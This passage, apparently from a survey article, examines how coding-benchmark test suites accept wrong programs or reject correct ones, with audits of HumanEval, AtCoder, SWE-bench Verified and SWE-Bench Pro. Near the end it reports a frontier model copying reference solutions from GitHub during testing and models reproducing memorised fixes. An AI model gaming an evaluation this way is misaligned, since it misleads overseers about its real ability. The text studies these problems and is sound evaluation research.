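At first, a dummy program could pass an average of 18.5% of the tests. One weak test asked a program for its help text but only checked that the program exited without reporting an error, which a program that does nothing can also do. The researchers then added an automatic check that flags tests with no real comparison, tests that accept either of two answers, and tests that look for fewer than 15 characters of output. The agent had to revise the flagged tests, which cut the rate to 3.7%. The researchers deleted the remaining tests that the dummy could pass.

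Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the revised tests, although their ranking stayed the same. A benchmark can evidently rank models correctly while greatly overstating how much of their code works. Even a dummy pass rate of zero is a low standard, because it shows only that every test rejects a program that does almost nothing, and not whether the tests would catch a program with one subtle mistake.

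### Known wrong programs

Programming contests collect wrong programs by the thousand, which makes it possible to test a suite on mistakes that somebody really made. The detection rate is the share of these programs that the suite rejects. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced TestCase-Eval, which has 500 problems from Codeforces and 200 wrong submissions for each. They write the rate for a suite of N tests as

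Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F_total|,

where F(t) is the set of wrong programs that test t rejects and F_total is the whole collection. Suppose there are ten wrong programs, and one test rejects numbers 1 to 5 while another rejects numbers 4 to 7. Together they reject seven, so Cov@2 is 70%. The overlap counts once.

The best model in that study, Qwen3-32B, reached 95.7% with 20 tests per problem, close to the 97.2% that two expert contestants reached on a sample of 20 problems. A second exercise gave a model one wrong program and asked for a single input that would expose it. Qwen3-32B succeeded on this task 43.8% of the time and the experts 93.3%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Twenty varied tests can reject most of a collection of wrong programs because many of the mistakes are easy to trigger, even if whoever wrote the tests cannot find a specific fault when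 shown the code.

An average detection rate also does not show how the misses are spread across problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter measure, verifier accuracy, for its collection TCGBench. A suite scores 1 on a problem if it rejects every known wrong program, and 0 otherwise. A suite that rejects 39 of 40 wrong programs for a problem has a detection rate of 97.5% and a verifier accuracy of 0 on that problem.

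TCGBench has 1,840 contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong submissions each. The researchers' own method generates tests using people's correct and incorrect solutions as a guide. Its tests rejected 90.62% of the wrong programs (the detection rate), but they rejected every wrong program on only 32.58% of the problems (the verifier accuracy). If the misses had been scattered at random, with 37 wrong programs per problem, that second figure would have been only about 3%. The misses must therefore cluster on certain problems, which is useful to know when deciding where to add tests. Collecting more wrong programs can lower verifier accuracy but never raise it, so figures from different collections are not comparable.

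Adding tests of the same kind soon stops helping. Ma and colleagues propose that, as the number of random tests grows, the detection rate levels off near

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ),

where p is the average chance that one test exposes an error and ρ is the correlation between tests, meaning how far they tend to expose the same errors. If p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, then 100 tests detect about 87% of wrong programs and no number of further tests gets past 89%. The formula is an approximation. A generator that can produce every valid input would find every error eventually, but for a rare error "eventually" may be longer than anybody can wait. In the researchers' experiments the curves did flatten out below 100%.

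Adding a different kind of test can expose more faulty programs than adding many similar ones. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each problem 20 random tests, 20 tests designed to break inefficient or careless programs, and 10 small special cases. The score of one model, Qwen3-235B, would have been 2.3 percentage points higher without the random tests and 13.3 points higher without the special cases.

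All of these rates depend on where the wrong programs come from, and TestCase-Eval and TCGBench both use programs written by people. Ma and colleagues found that people's errors are much more varied than language models' errors, which cluster tightly. Model-generated tests also caught people's errors less reliably than models' errors. A high detection rate on contest submissions is therefore indirect evidence of how well a suite would catch errors in the model-written programs that a coding benchmark tests.

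### How many tests are enough for a set of errors?

Large collections contain the same mistake many times over. If 95 of 100 wrong programs share one easy error, a suite that catches only that error scores 95%. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, deal with this by arranging the results in a table. Each row is a wrong program and each column is a test, with a 1 where the program fails and a 0 where it passes. This is their example:

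| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail in the same way, so the four programs show three patterns of error. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so its results can be worked out from theirs. The table has rank 3, where rank is the largest number of columns you can choose so that none can be built from the others by adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants.

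Tests 1, 2 and 4 are therefore enough to reject all four programs and distinguish the three patterns. Any program in the table that passes those tests must also pass test 3. In general, a suite never needs more tests than the rank to reject every program in the table and distinguish their patterns. It may need fewer if the only aim is to reject the programs. Here, tests 3 and 4 together reject all four.

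The same reasoning limits how many wrong programs one needs to keep. Luo and colleagues first discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. For each problem, they then kept as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones whose failures overlapped as little as possible. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. Tests from the best combination of model and test-generation method rejected 63% of them. On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated by LiveCodeBench's method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of the selected ones.

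Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. The full collection weights each mistake by how often contestants made it, while the selected one gives rare mistakes much more weight. Estimating how often a suite will be wrong requires realistic frequencies, ideally those of models' own mistakes. The selected collection is more informative about rare faults.

The rank bounds the number of tests only for the error patterns already in the table. A wrong program that passes every official test would count as correct and never enter the table. Adding it would not change the rank, because its row would be all zeros. For calculators tested only on sums, the version that runs visitors' code would have such a row. Even the known wrong programs had more faults than the table recorded. Luo and colleagues found that some programs with wrong answers on the official tests crashed or ran out of time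 on newly generated ones. They reduced the load on the machine to check whether overload was the cause, and the rate of these failures hardly changed.

### Combinations of settings

Combinatorial coverage requires neither the code nor a collection of wrong programs. The tester lists the things that can vary, such as the browser, the language and the type of account, and picks a few values for each. Coverage of strength t is then the share of all combinations of values for t of these parameters that appear together in at least one test. With k parameters of v values each, there are

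C(k, t) × vᵗ

combinations to cover. Three on/off switches have 12 combinations of two. Four tests can include them all: every switch off, and then each of the three ways to have exactly two switches on. Trying every possible setting would take eight tests.

The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a table, called a covering array, of 13 tests for ten on/off settings. The 13 tests include every combination of values for any three settings, 960 in all, whereas testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

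The case for testing only small combinations of parameters comes from bug reports. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two parameters were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six. People wrote all of that software, so the figures may not apply to programs written by language models.

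The measure also depends on which properties and values the tester lists. For the calculator, a tester might vary the operator, the number of brackets, the sign of the numbers and the spacing. A suite could cover every combination of these and still send only arithmetic. It would test for code injection only if the tester had included "text that is not a sum" among the possible values. As with code coverage, a combination counts as covered whether or not the test checks the result.

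## How many wrong programs do current suites accept?

Researchers find out how many wrong programs a suite has accepted by running the programs that passed it against further tests. Because a program has to pass every test, adding tests can never raise a score, so a drop doesn't prove much by itself. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of how researchers judge software repairs, point out that whether the newly rejected programs are really faulty depends on the expected answers in the new tests. Researchers have obtained those answers in different ways, and some have checked them much more carefully than others.

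### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used a tool called EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval. By their count, HumanEval had 9.6 tests per problem on average (its makers had counted 7.7), and EvalPlus raised this to 764.1. They first showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asked it for difficult new ones. A program then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number, dropping an item from a list or repeating part of a text. For each problem, the researchers also wrote conditions for valid inputs, for example that a number must be positive, and discarded inputs that broke them. The reference solution supplied the expected answers.

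One program that HumanEval wrongly accepted was ChatGPT's answer to a problem about two lists. The function should return the elements that both lists contain, in ascending order and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorts the shared elements correctly, but its last step turns them into a set, a Python structure that removes repeats and does not preserve order. With HumanEval's inputs, the numbers happened to come out in ascending order, but if both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

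Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, which is a problem because their method takes its answers from those solutions.

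Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. A subset of 16.1 tests per problem worked about as well as the full set. It was chosen to run the same branches, reject the same mutants and catch the same wrong programs from other models. The subset has less than twice as many tests as HumanEval already had, so HumanEval's main weakness was its choice of inputs rather than their number.

The models of 2023 are obsolete, but many later audits use the same method, in which a language model generates test inputs and a trusted program computes the expected outputs.

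### Contest problems

Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's generated tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. If those rates held generally, a model that passed 30% of the hard problems would really have solved about 18%. Ma and colleagues attribute the missed errors partly to LiveCodeBench's reliance on random inputs, many of which expose the same few errors.

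Tests accept even more wrong programs when a model writes them, including the expected outputs, from the problem description alone. In the same study, such tests often caught fewer than 60% of known wrong programs, and the models' own solutions passed them easily. Model-written tests also accept wrong repairs to existing software. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 229 patches written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that a model had generated, but 50 of them (22%) then failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches (33%) failed. These are older models, but developers who let an agent write both the code and its tests rely on the same arrangement.

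Official contest tests should catch more wrong programs. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the organizers' complete tests for 232 problems from China's national olympiad and an international university contest, about 32 tests per problem. Every model's score fell as more of these tests were applied, so the benchmark uses all of them. This doesn't show what the official tests themselves might miss.

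### An audit of AtCoder's official tests

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. For each of 106 problems, they gave a coding agent (a language model with tools for writing and running code) the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests, the verdicts or the programs under audit. The agent wrote up to 50 inputs meant to break faulty programs. The researchers then ran 20,375 accepted C++ programs, up to 200 per problem, on these inputs.

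A program can give an unexpected answer without being wrong, because the expected answer may be mistaken or the input may break the problem's rules, so the researchers checked every finding in several ways. The expected answer came from agreement among eight accepted human-written solutions, including the one the agent had seen. The researchers then compared each finding with the outputs of 80 accepted programs and dropped it if most of those outputs matched that of the program suspected of being wrong. A validator also had to confirm that the input followed the problem's rules. A language model wrote the validator from the problem statement alone, and the researchers used it only if it accepted every official input for that problem and rejected an empty one.

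The main count used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Its tests rejected 746 programs for errors that the official tests had apparently missed. Ten were excluded because the official tests had already caught them for being too slow, and seven because their results could not be reproduced. The vote among accepted programs removed another 125, 123 of them from a single problem, and 15 more were excluded because their answers differed only by rounding. That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited, of which 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. They were spread over 74 of the 106 problems, and few were close copies of each other. A model that had not seen the expected answers also wrote fresh solutions, and these disagreed with none of those answers.

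Four other agents went through the same checks and found between 514 and 597 wrong programs each. All five together found 906, or 4.4%. Adding the other agents raised the total by more than half, so there are probably more errors to find. The legality check removed none of Codex's findings, but across the other agents it removed 1,094 programs because every input offered as evidence against them broke the rules. Without this check, the total would have been more than twice as high.

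Even so, the official tests caught more wrong programs than any one agent's tests. The researchers ran both kinds of test on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, excluding those rejected for being too slow. The official tests caught 93.6% of these, and the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official ones caught. The catch rate for random tests was 10.9 percentage points below that of the official tests. The agents' tests are therefore a useful addition to AtCoder's own, but not a replacement for them.

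People wrote all of these programs, so 2.9% is not an estimate of how often AtCoder's tests would accept a wrong program written by a language model. It also isn't a rate for AtCoder as a whole, because the researchers took the first 200 accepted programs for each problem instead of a random sample.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did use programs written by models. On 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026, 596 of the models' solutions passed the sample tests. Further tests showed that at least 63 of these (10.6%) were wrong. With 50 inputs per problem, tests generated by the CodeContests+ method caught 80.9% of the 63, and an agent's tests caught 95.2%. The 63 include only wrong solutions that at least one of the compared methods caught, so 80.9% and 95.2% are not shares of all wrong solutions.

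### UTBoost and the first new tests for SWE-bench

Repairs to existing software are harder to audit than contest programs, because an issue rarely specifies everything the repaired software should do. The developers' patch is usually the only reference solution.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the issue, the project's code and the developers' tests, choose where to add new tests, and write them. They ran the new tests on the developers' patch and on patches by coding agents. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

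One task is to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test has values missing from both. UTBoost added a test with values missing only from x, and a patch by an IBM agent then stopped with an error because the two inputs no longer had the same length.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. The researchers also found 79 patches that had been wrongly recorded as passing because the software that reads the test results sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. Better tests would not have prevented those errors.

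### SWE-ABS

In *SWE-ABS*, some of the same researchers later reported a much larger problem (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They collected patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The benchmark's tests had accepted 11,041 of these patches. The researchers then used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

The coverage stage looks for relevant code that the tests do not run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' patch and their tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then reviews these for checks too closely tied to the developers' patch. For Astropy, an astronomy library, it had written a test that required an exact error message. The revised test requires only that the message mention what the program expected, what it found, and the columns concerned. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched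 lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to run them.

The mutation stage targets faults that tests can miss even when they run all the relevant code. GPT-5 alters the developers' patch to produce mutants that are slightly wrong but still pass. For example, another Astropy issue is a request for the library to ignore capitalization when it reads a certain kind of file, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. One mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the existing tests. Language models vote three times on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the developers' patch. If a mutant that behaves differently passes, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If a mutant that behaves the same way fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it. On a sample of 100 mutants, the models'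 judgments about behaviour agreed with people's 98 times.

A Django task illustrates what the new tests catch. The task is to make Django pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program in an environment variable, a named text value that one program hands to another. The developers' patch therefore converts the password to text first. The original tests use only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed them. The new tests also try a number as the password, and all 25 patches fail.

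The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. On 251 of the 500 tasks, they rejected at least one patch that had passed before. The agent TRAE, with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

Most of this drop came from asking GPT-5 for more tests. Its initial tests alone lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. The search for unused code increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the mutants increased it to 14.6. This agrees with the earlier evidence that mutants still help find useful tests after coverage has stopped helping.

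When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches, the tests rejected only 105 patches and strengthened only 10 tasks (2%), compared with the 26 tasks UTBoost reported. The difference may come from the patches, since a task counts as strengthened only if a submitted patch passed the old tests and fails the new ones. UTBoost used agents from 2024, and later agents may no longer make some of the mistakes its tests detect.

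### Are the new tests fair?

SWE-ABS derives its tests from the developers' patch, so the tests could reject a patch that meets every requirement in the issue. The Django password is a borderline case. In the paper's summary, the issue is about how to pass the password and does not mention numeric passwords. Without the conversion, though, the program would fail for anyone who had entered one. One can reasonably call the conversion good practice and still doubt that a patch needs it to resolve the issue.

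Other rejections are easier to defend. Django's administration pages have a button that saves a copy of an item as a new one. According to the issue, the button should appear for people with permission to add items, instead of those with permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests didn't include a user who could add items but not change them, so the patch passed.

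The opposite happened with pytest, a testing tool that crashed in one mode when it tried to display binary data. The developers' patch displays the data safely and cuts it off at 42 characters. SWE-ABS generated a test that requires the output to be no longer than 42 characters. The issue doesn't call for that limit, so a patch that fixed the crash but allowed longer output would have failed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found unfair tests in 53 of them. They revised or removed these tests, and the count of 2,184 reflects those corrections. The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the total, which they call a false-negative rate. As Wu and colleagues note, this figure does not measure the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

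The paper also reports that leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. The 53 tasks make up about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, and the other 18 mostly involved smaller mistakes, such as mishandling an empty input. These results help show how the patches go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that the rejections were fair, because no category covers a correct patch that failed an unfair test.

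### A stricter filter gives a lower figure

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) independently audited SWE-bench Verified with a tool called PROBE, which, like SWE-ABS, makes altered versions of the developers' patch. In 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered version passed the original tests, although a few of these versions may have been equivalent to the developers' patch.

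PROBE is more selective about tests. A new test must pass on the developers' patch and fail on one of the altered versions. It must also still pass after PROBE rewrites that patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. A language model then discards tests that seem to depend on one way of writing the code. The last two steps removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

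One of the tests caught a faulty patch that TRAE had submitted for Django. The task was to change how the `escape` function writes certain characters. Another function, `urlize`, has to convert those characters back before it can handle a web address. The developers updated both functions, but TRAE updated only `escape`. The original tests checked only the output of `escape`, so they missed the resulting error in `urlize`.

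PROBE's tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.6. They rejected 329 of the agents' about 3,850 passing patches, or 8.5%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scored 72.4% with PROBE's tests, ten points more than with SWE-ABS's. For six other agents that appear in both papers with the same original score, the gap is 5.6 to 8.2 points.

The gap may exist because PROBE misses errors that SWE-ABS finds, because SWE-ABS rejects more correct patches, or both. The first is more plausible because PROBE used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5. Li and colleagues checked by hand 66 of the 329 patches that PROBE rejected. Their results section describes all 66 as invalid, though they later mention one ambiguous case. If that sample is typical, nearly all of PROBE's rejections are sound, and 8.5% is a fairly safe minimum for these ten agents.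 SWE-ABS's figure of 19.8% has less support.

PROBE certainly misses some errors. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost's method on the same patches, using GPT-5-mini. It rejected 129, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329. Even if UTBoost's method wrongly rejected some patches, the overlap is so small that the two methods together are unlikely to have found most of the errors.

### When nobody can tell whether a patch is wrong

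Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, an audit of 877 passing patches by three systems on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench normally runs only part of each project's tests, and when the auditors ran all of them, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The auditors also generated inputs on which the systems' and the developers' patches might behave differently, and found a suspicious difference for 260 patches (29.6%). The project's own tests had missed 215 of these. In some cases where the patches disagree, it is not clear which behaviour is correct.

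The auditors then examined 77 of the suspicious patches closely. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51, so between 29% and 95% of this sample was wrong. People quoting the result can easily lose that uncertainty. Li and colleagues, for instance, cite research showing that 29.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, which matches the share that PatchDiff only flagged as suspicious.

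### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks than Verified, but its tests do not seem stronger. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of the tasks that at least one agent had solved. On 97 of them, the new tests rejected a patch that had passed before, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average. The new tests rejected such patches on 49 of 65 Python tasks and two of 11 TypeScript tasks, although 11 tasks are too few to say much about TypeScript.

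The public audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One example is the set of tests for registration without an email address in NodeBB, a program for running forums. The auditor guesses that the benchmark's makers accepted any change that edited a test file. NodeBB's developers had edited the existing tests to match a change in how the code calls a function, but had added no test for the new feature. Tests edited this way can still go from failing to passing, so the selection procedure does not filter them out.

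Another task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its developers mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and later corrected the mistake. SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from before the correction. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it, and passes only if the result is "false". The test therefore accepts code that repeats the developers' mistake and rejects code that implements the operator correctly.

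The auditor used Claude to analyse individual tasks, but anyone can check these two cases against the tests. The two cases do not show how often such errors affect a score, though audits by Datacurve and OpenAI also found tests that were too lenient.

### Comparing the rates

Each of these audits gives the share of some group of passing programs that further tests showed to be wrong, but the groups differ.

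| Suite and audit | Programs examined | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Ma and colleagues | Models' passing solutions, medium problems | not stated here | 20% |
| LiveCodeBench, same audit | Models' passing solutions, hard problems | not stated here | 40% |
| AtCoder, Xie and colleagues, one agent | 20,375 accepted programs by people | 589 | 2.9% |
| AtCoder, same audit, five agents | The same 20,375 | 906 | 4.4% |
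| SWE-bench Verified, Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 passing patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 | 15.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues | About 3,850 passing patches by ten agents | 329 | 8.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches by 30 agents | 2,184 | 19.8% |

EvalPlus is not in the table because it reports drops in pass@k for several values of k, rather than shares of a group of programs.

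UTBoost's 15.7% covers only tasks that the researchers already knew to have weak tests, so it is not directly comparable to SWE-ABS's 19.8%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 1.0% of all 11,041 patches in the SWE-ABS study. AtCoder's rate is much lower than LiveCodeBench's, but the AtCoder audit used people's programs and official tests, while the LiveCodeBench audit used models' programs and generated tests. The figures don't separate the effect of the programs from that of the tests. None of the rates include working patches that a project's maintainers would reject for other reasons, as METR found they often would.

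The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on the model as well as the suite. If a model wrote only correct programs, that share would be zero even for a suite with no useful tests. The share of wrong programs that the suite accepts is a better measure of the suite.

The published scores for TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong patches that the original tests accept. Those tests accepted 394 of its 500 patches and rejected 106. SWE-ABS's tests rejected 83 of the 394. If all 189 rejected patches were wrong, the original tests accepted 83 of 189 wrong patches, or 44%. PROBE's tests rejected 32 of the 394, which gives 32 of 138, or 23%. Both estimates are too low if some wrong patches remain undetected or if some of the 106 were correct, and too high if the added tests rejected correct patches.

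## Why do suites also reject correct programs?

A specification usually leaves room for many correct programs, and a fair test suite has to accept all of them. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Django crashes when a web request contains a date with an enormous year. The task is to fix the crash, but the issue doesn't specify what the code should return instead. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A model could reasonably write code that returns the date as submitted, as Django already does with other invalid dates, but that code would fail the test.

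Adding tests can make this worse. A program has to pass every test, so a new test can reject a correct program but can't reverse another test's wrong rejection. If each test independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of 10 tests would reject it about 10% of the time, and a suite of 50 almost 40% of the time. Real tests are not independent, but the risk still grows with each one. For example, Yu and colleagues checked the tests that SWE-ABS added to catch wrong patches and found that they were at first unfair in 53 of 500 tasks.

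Language models often write tests that reject correct programs. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from a specification for 291 tasks. Their checks accepted a program that violated the specification on 18% to 35% of the tasks, and rejected one that satisfied it on 15% to 27%. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the checks its system generated for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

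*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that researchers found in their own checks while building a suite. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. Part of that imbalance may arise because false rejections are easier to find. Anyone who runs the reference solution will notice at once if the suite rejects it, but finding a false acceptance takes a wrong program that happens to pass.

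### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-benchVerified. It chose the tasks that o3, one of its models from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, which made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible for even a very capable model or person to solve.

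The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required an implementation detail missing from the task description. OpenAI calls these tests narrow. One example is the pylint test mentioned earlier, which imports a function named get_annotation. The user who filed the issue wanted a tool's diagrams of a program's classes to show the type of each value, and did not mention that function.

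In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked features that the description left out. OpenAI calls these wide tests. One example is for SymPy's function nthroot_mod, which solves equations such as x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17), where x⁵ and 289 must leave the same remainder when divided by 17. That remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function missed it. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and extended the function to divisors that are not prime. The benchmark's description covers only the missing solution, but the tests cover all three issues. Models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other issues. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

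The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500: 49 with narrow tests, 26 with wide ones and seven with other faults. OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. It is unlikely to be zero, since a model can pass an unfair test by making the same choice as the developers.

Two later studies looked at all 500 tasks. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared each issue with the pull request that supplied its tests and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). Some mismatches don't cause false rejections. In three tasks, for example, the pull request only finished a repair that an earlier one had begun. But mismatches were common among the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the leaderboard had solved, occurring in 14 of them.

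Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. They flagged a task as unfair when both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those tasks were fairly clear cases, and borderline ones may be harder to judge. The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. On average, the 30 leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

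The three counts (68, 82 and 117) differ partly because the researchers looked for different things. For example, Wang and his colleagues' method would not count a narrow test as a mismatch merely because it required a particular function name, but the other two audits would count that as a fault.

### How leaked solutions hide the flaw

Unfair tests should be easy to spot because strong models will keep failing them, unless those models were trained on the correct fixes. Models tested on SWE-bench may have been, since its issues and fixes are public and AI companies train their models on public code.

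The tests for one Django task use a new parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1. The model could therefore use information from outside the task to meet a requirement missing from the description. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, since a model can sometimes guess a name or work it out from nearby code.

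To look for memorized solutions more directly, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for a bug in how Django checks usernames, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce.

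Memorization therefore distorts comparisons between models. If two models fix the diagram tool equally well, only the one that has memorized the name get_annotation passes. Memorization also makes the benchmark harder to repair, because an unfair task that some models pass looks like an ordinary hard task. A rising score could mean models are getting better at programming, or that more of them have seen the answers.

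A model can also find the answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A solution copied from the developers' fix includes whatever names and wording the tests require, so copying hides unfair tests in the same way.

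### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. In July, it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review.

OpenAI then reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review could have found faults in the other 445 tasks, because both covered only the 286.

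Most kinds of fault that OpenAI lists make correct programs fail: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit tested requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little instead let incorrect programs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. Even the higher figure may be too low, since SWE-ABS found that wrong patches had passed on nearly two-thirds of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it examined.

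OpenAI retracted its recommendation five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore cannot check the verdicts, or exclude the broken tasks and recompute a model's score.

In October, Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, which maintains the original benchmark, released a repaired version. They changed 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instruction never stated. One task, from the security scanner vuls, is to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instruction led models to report the name of its folder, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task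 in earlier runs, but all five systems the team tested solved it after the instruction was changed to include removing ".app".

A larger group, 247 tasks, had problems in the software that runs the tests. Some tasks counted a whole file of tests as a single result, so an unreliable test of an unrelated feature could fail a correct patch. Others ran the tests for the entire project and exhausted the machine's memory. These failures lower the score even though they have nothing to do with the patch or how strict its tests are. Not all of the 480 tasks gave wrong verdicts, though, and some of the edits fixed no defect.

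The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that programming difficulty caused few of the leading models' earlier failures, although the models have also improved since then.

### Datacurve's comparison

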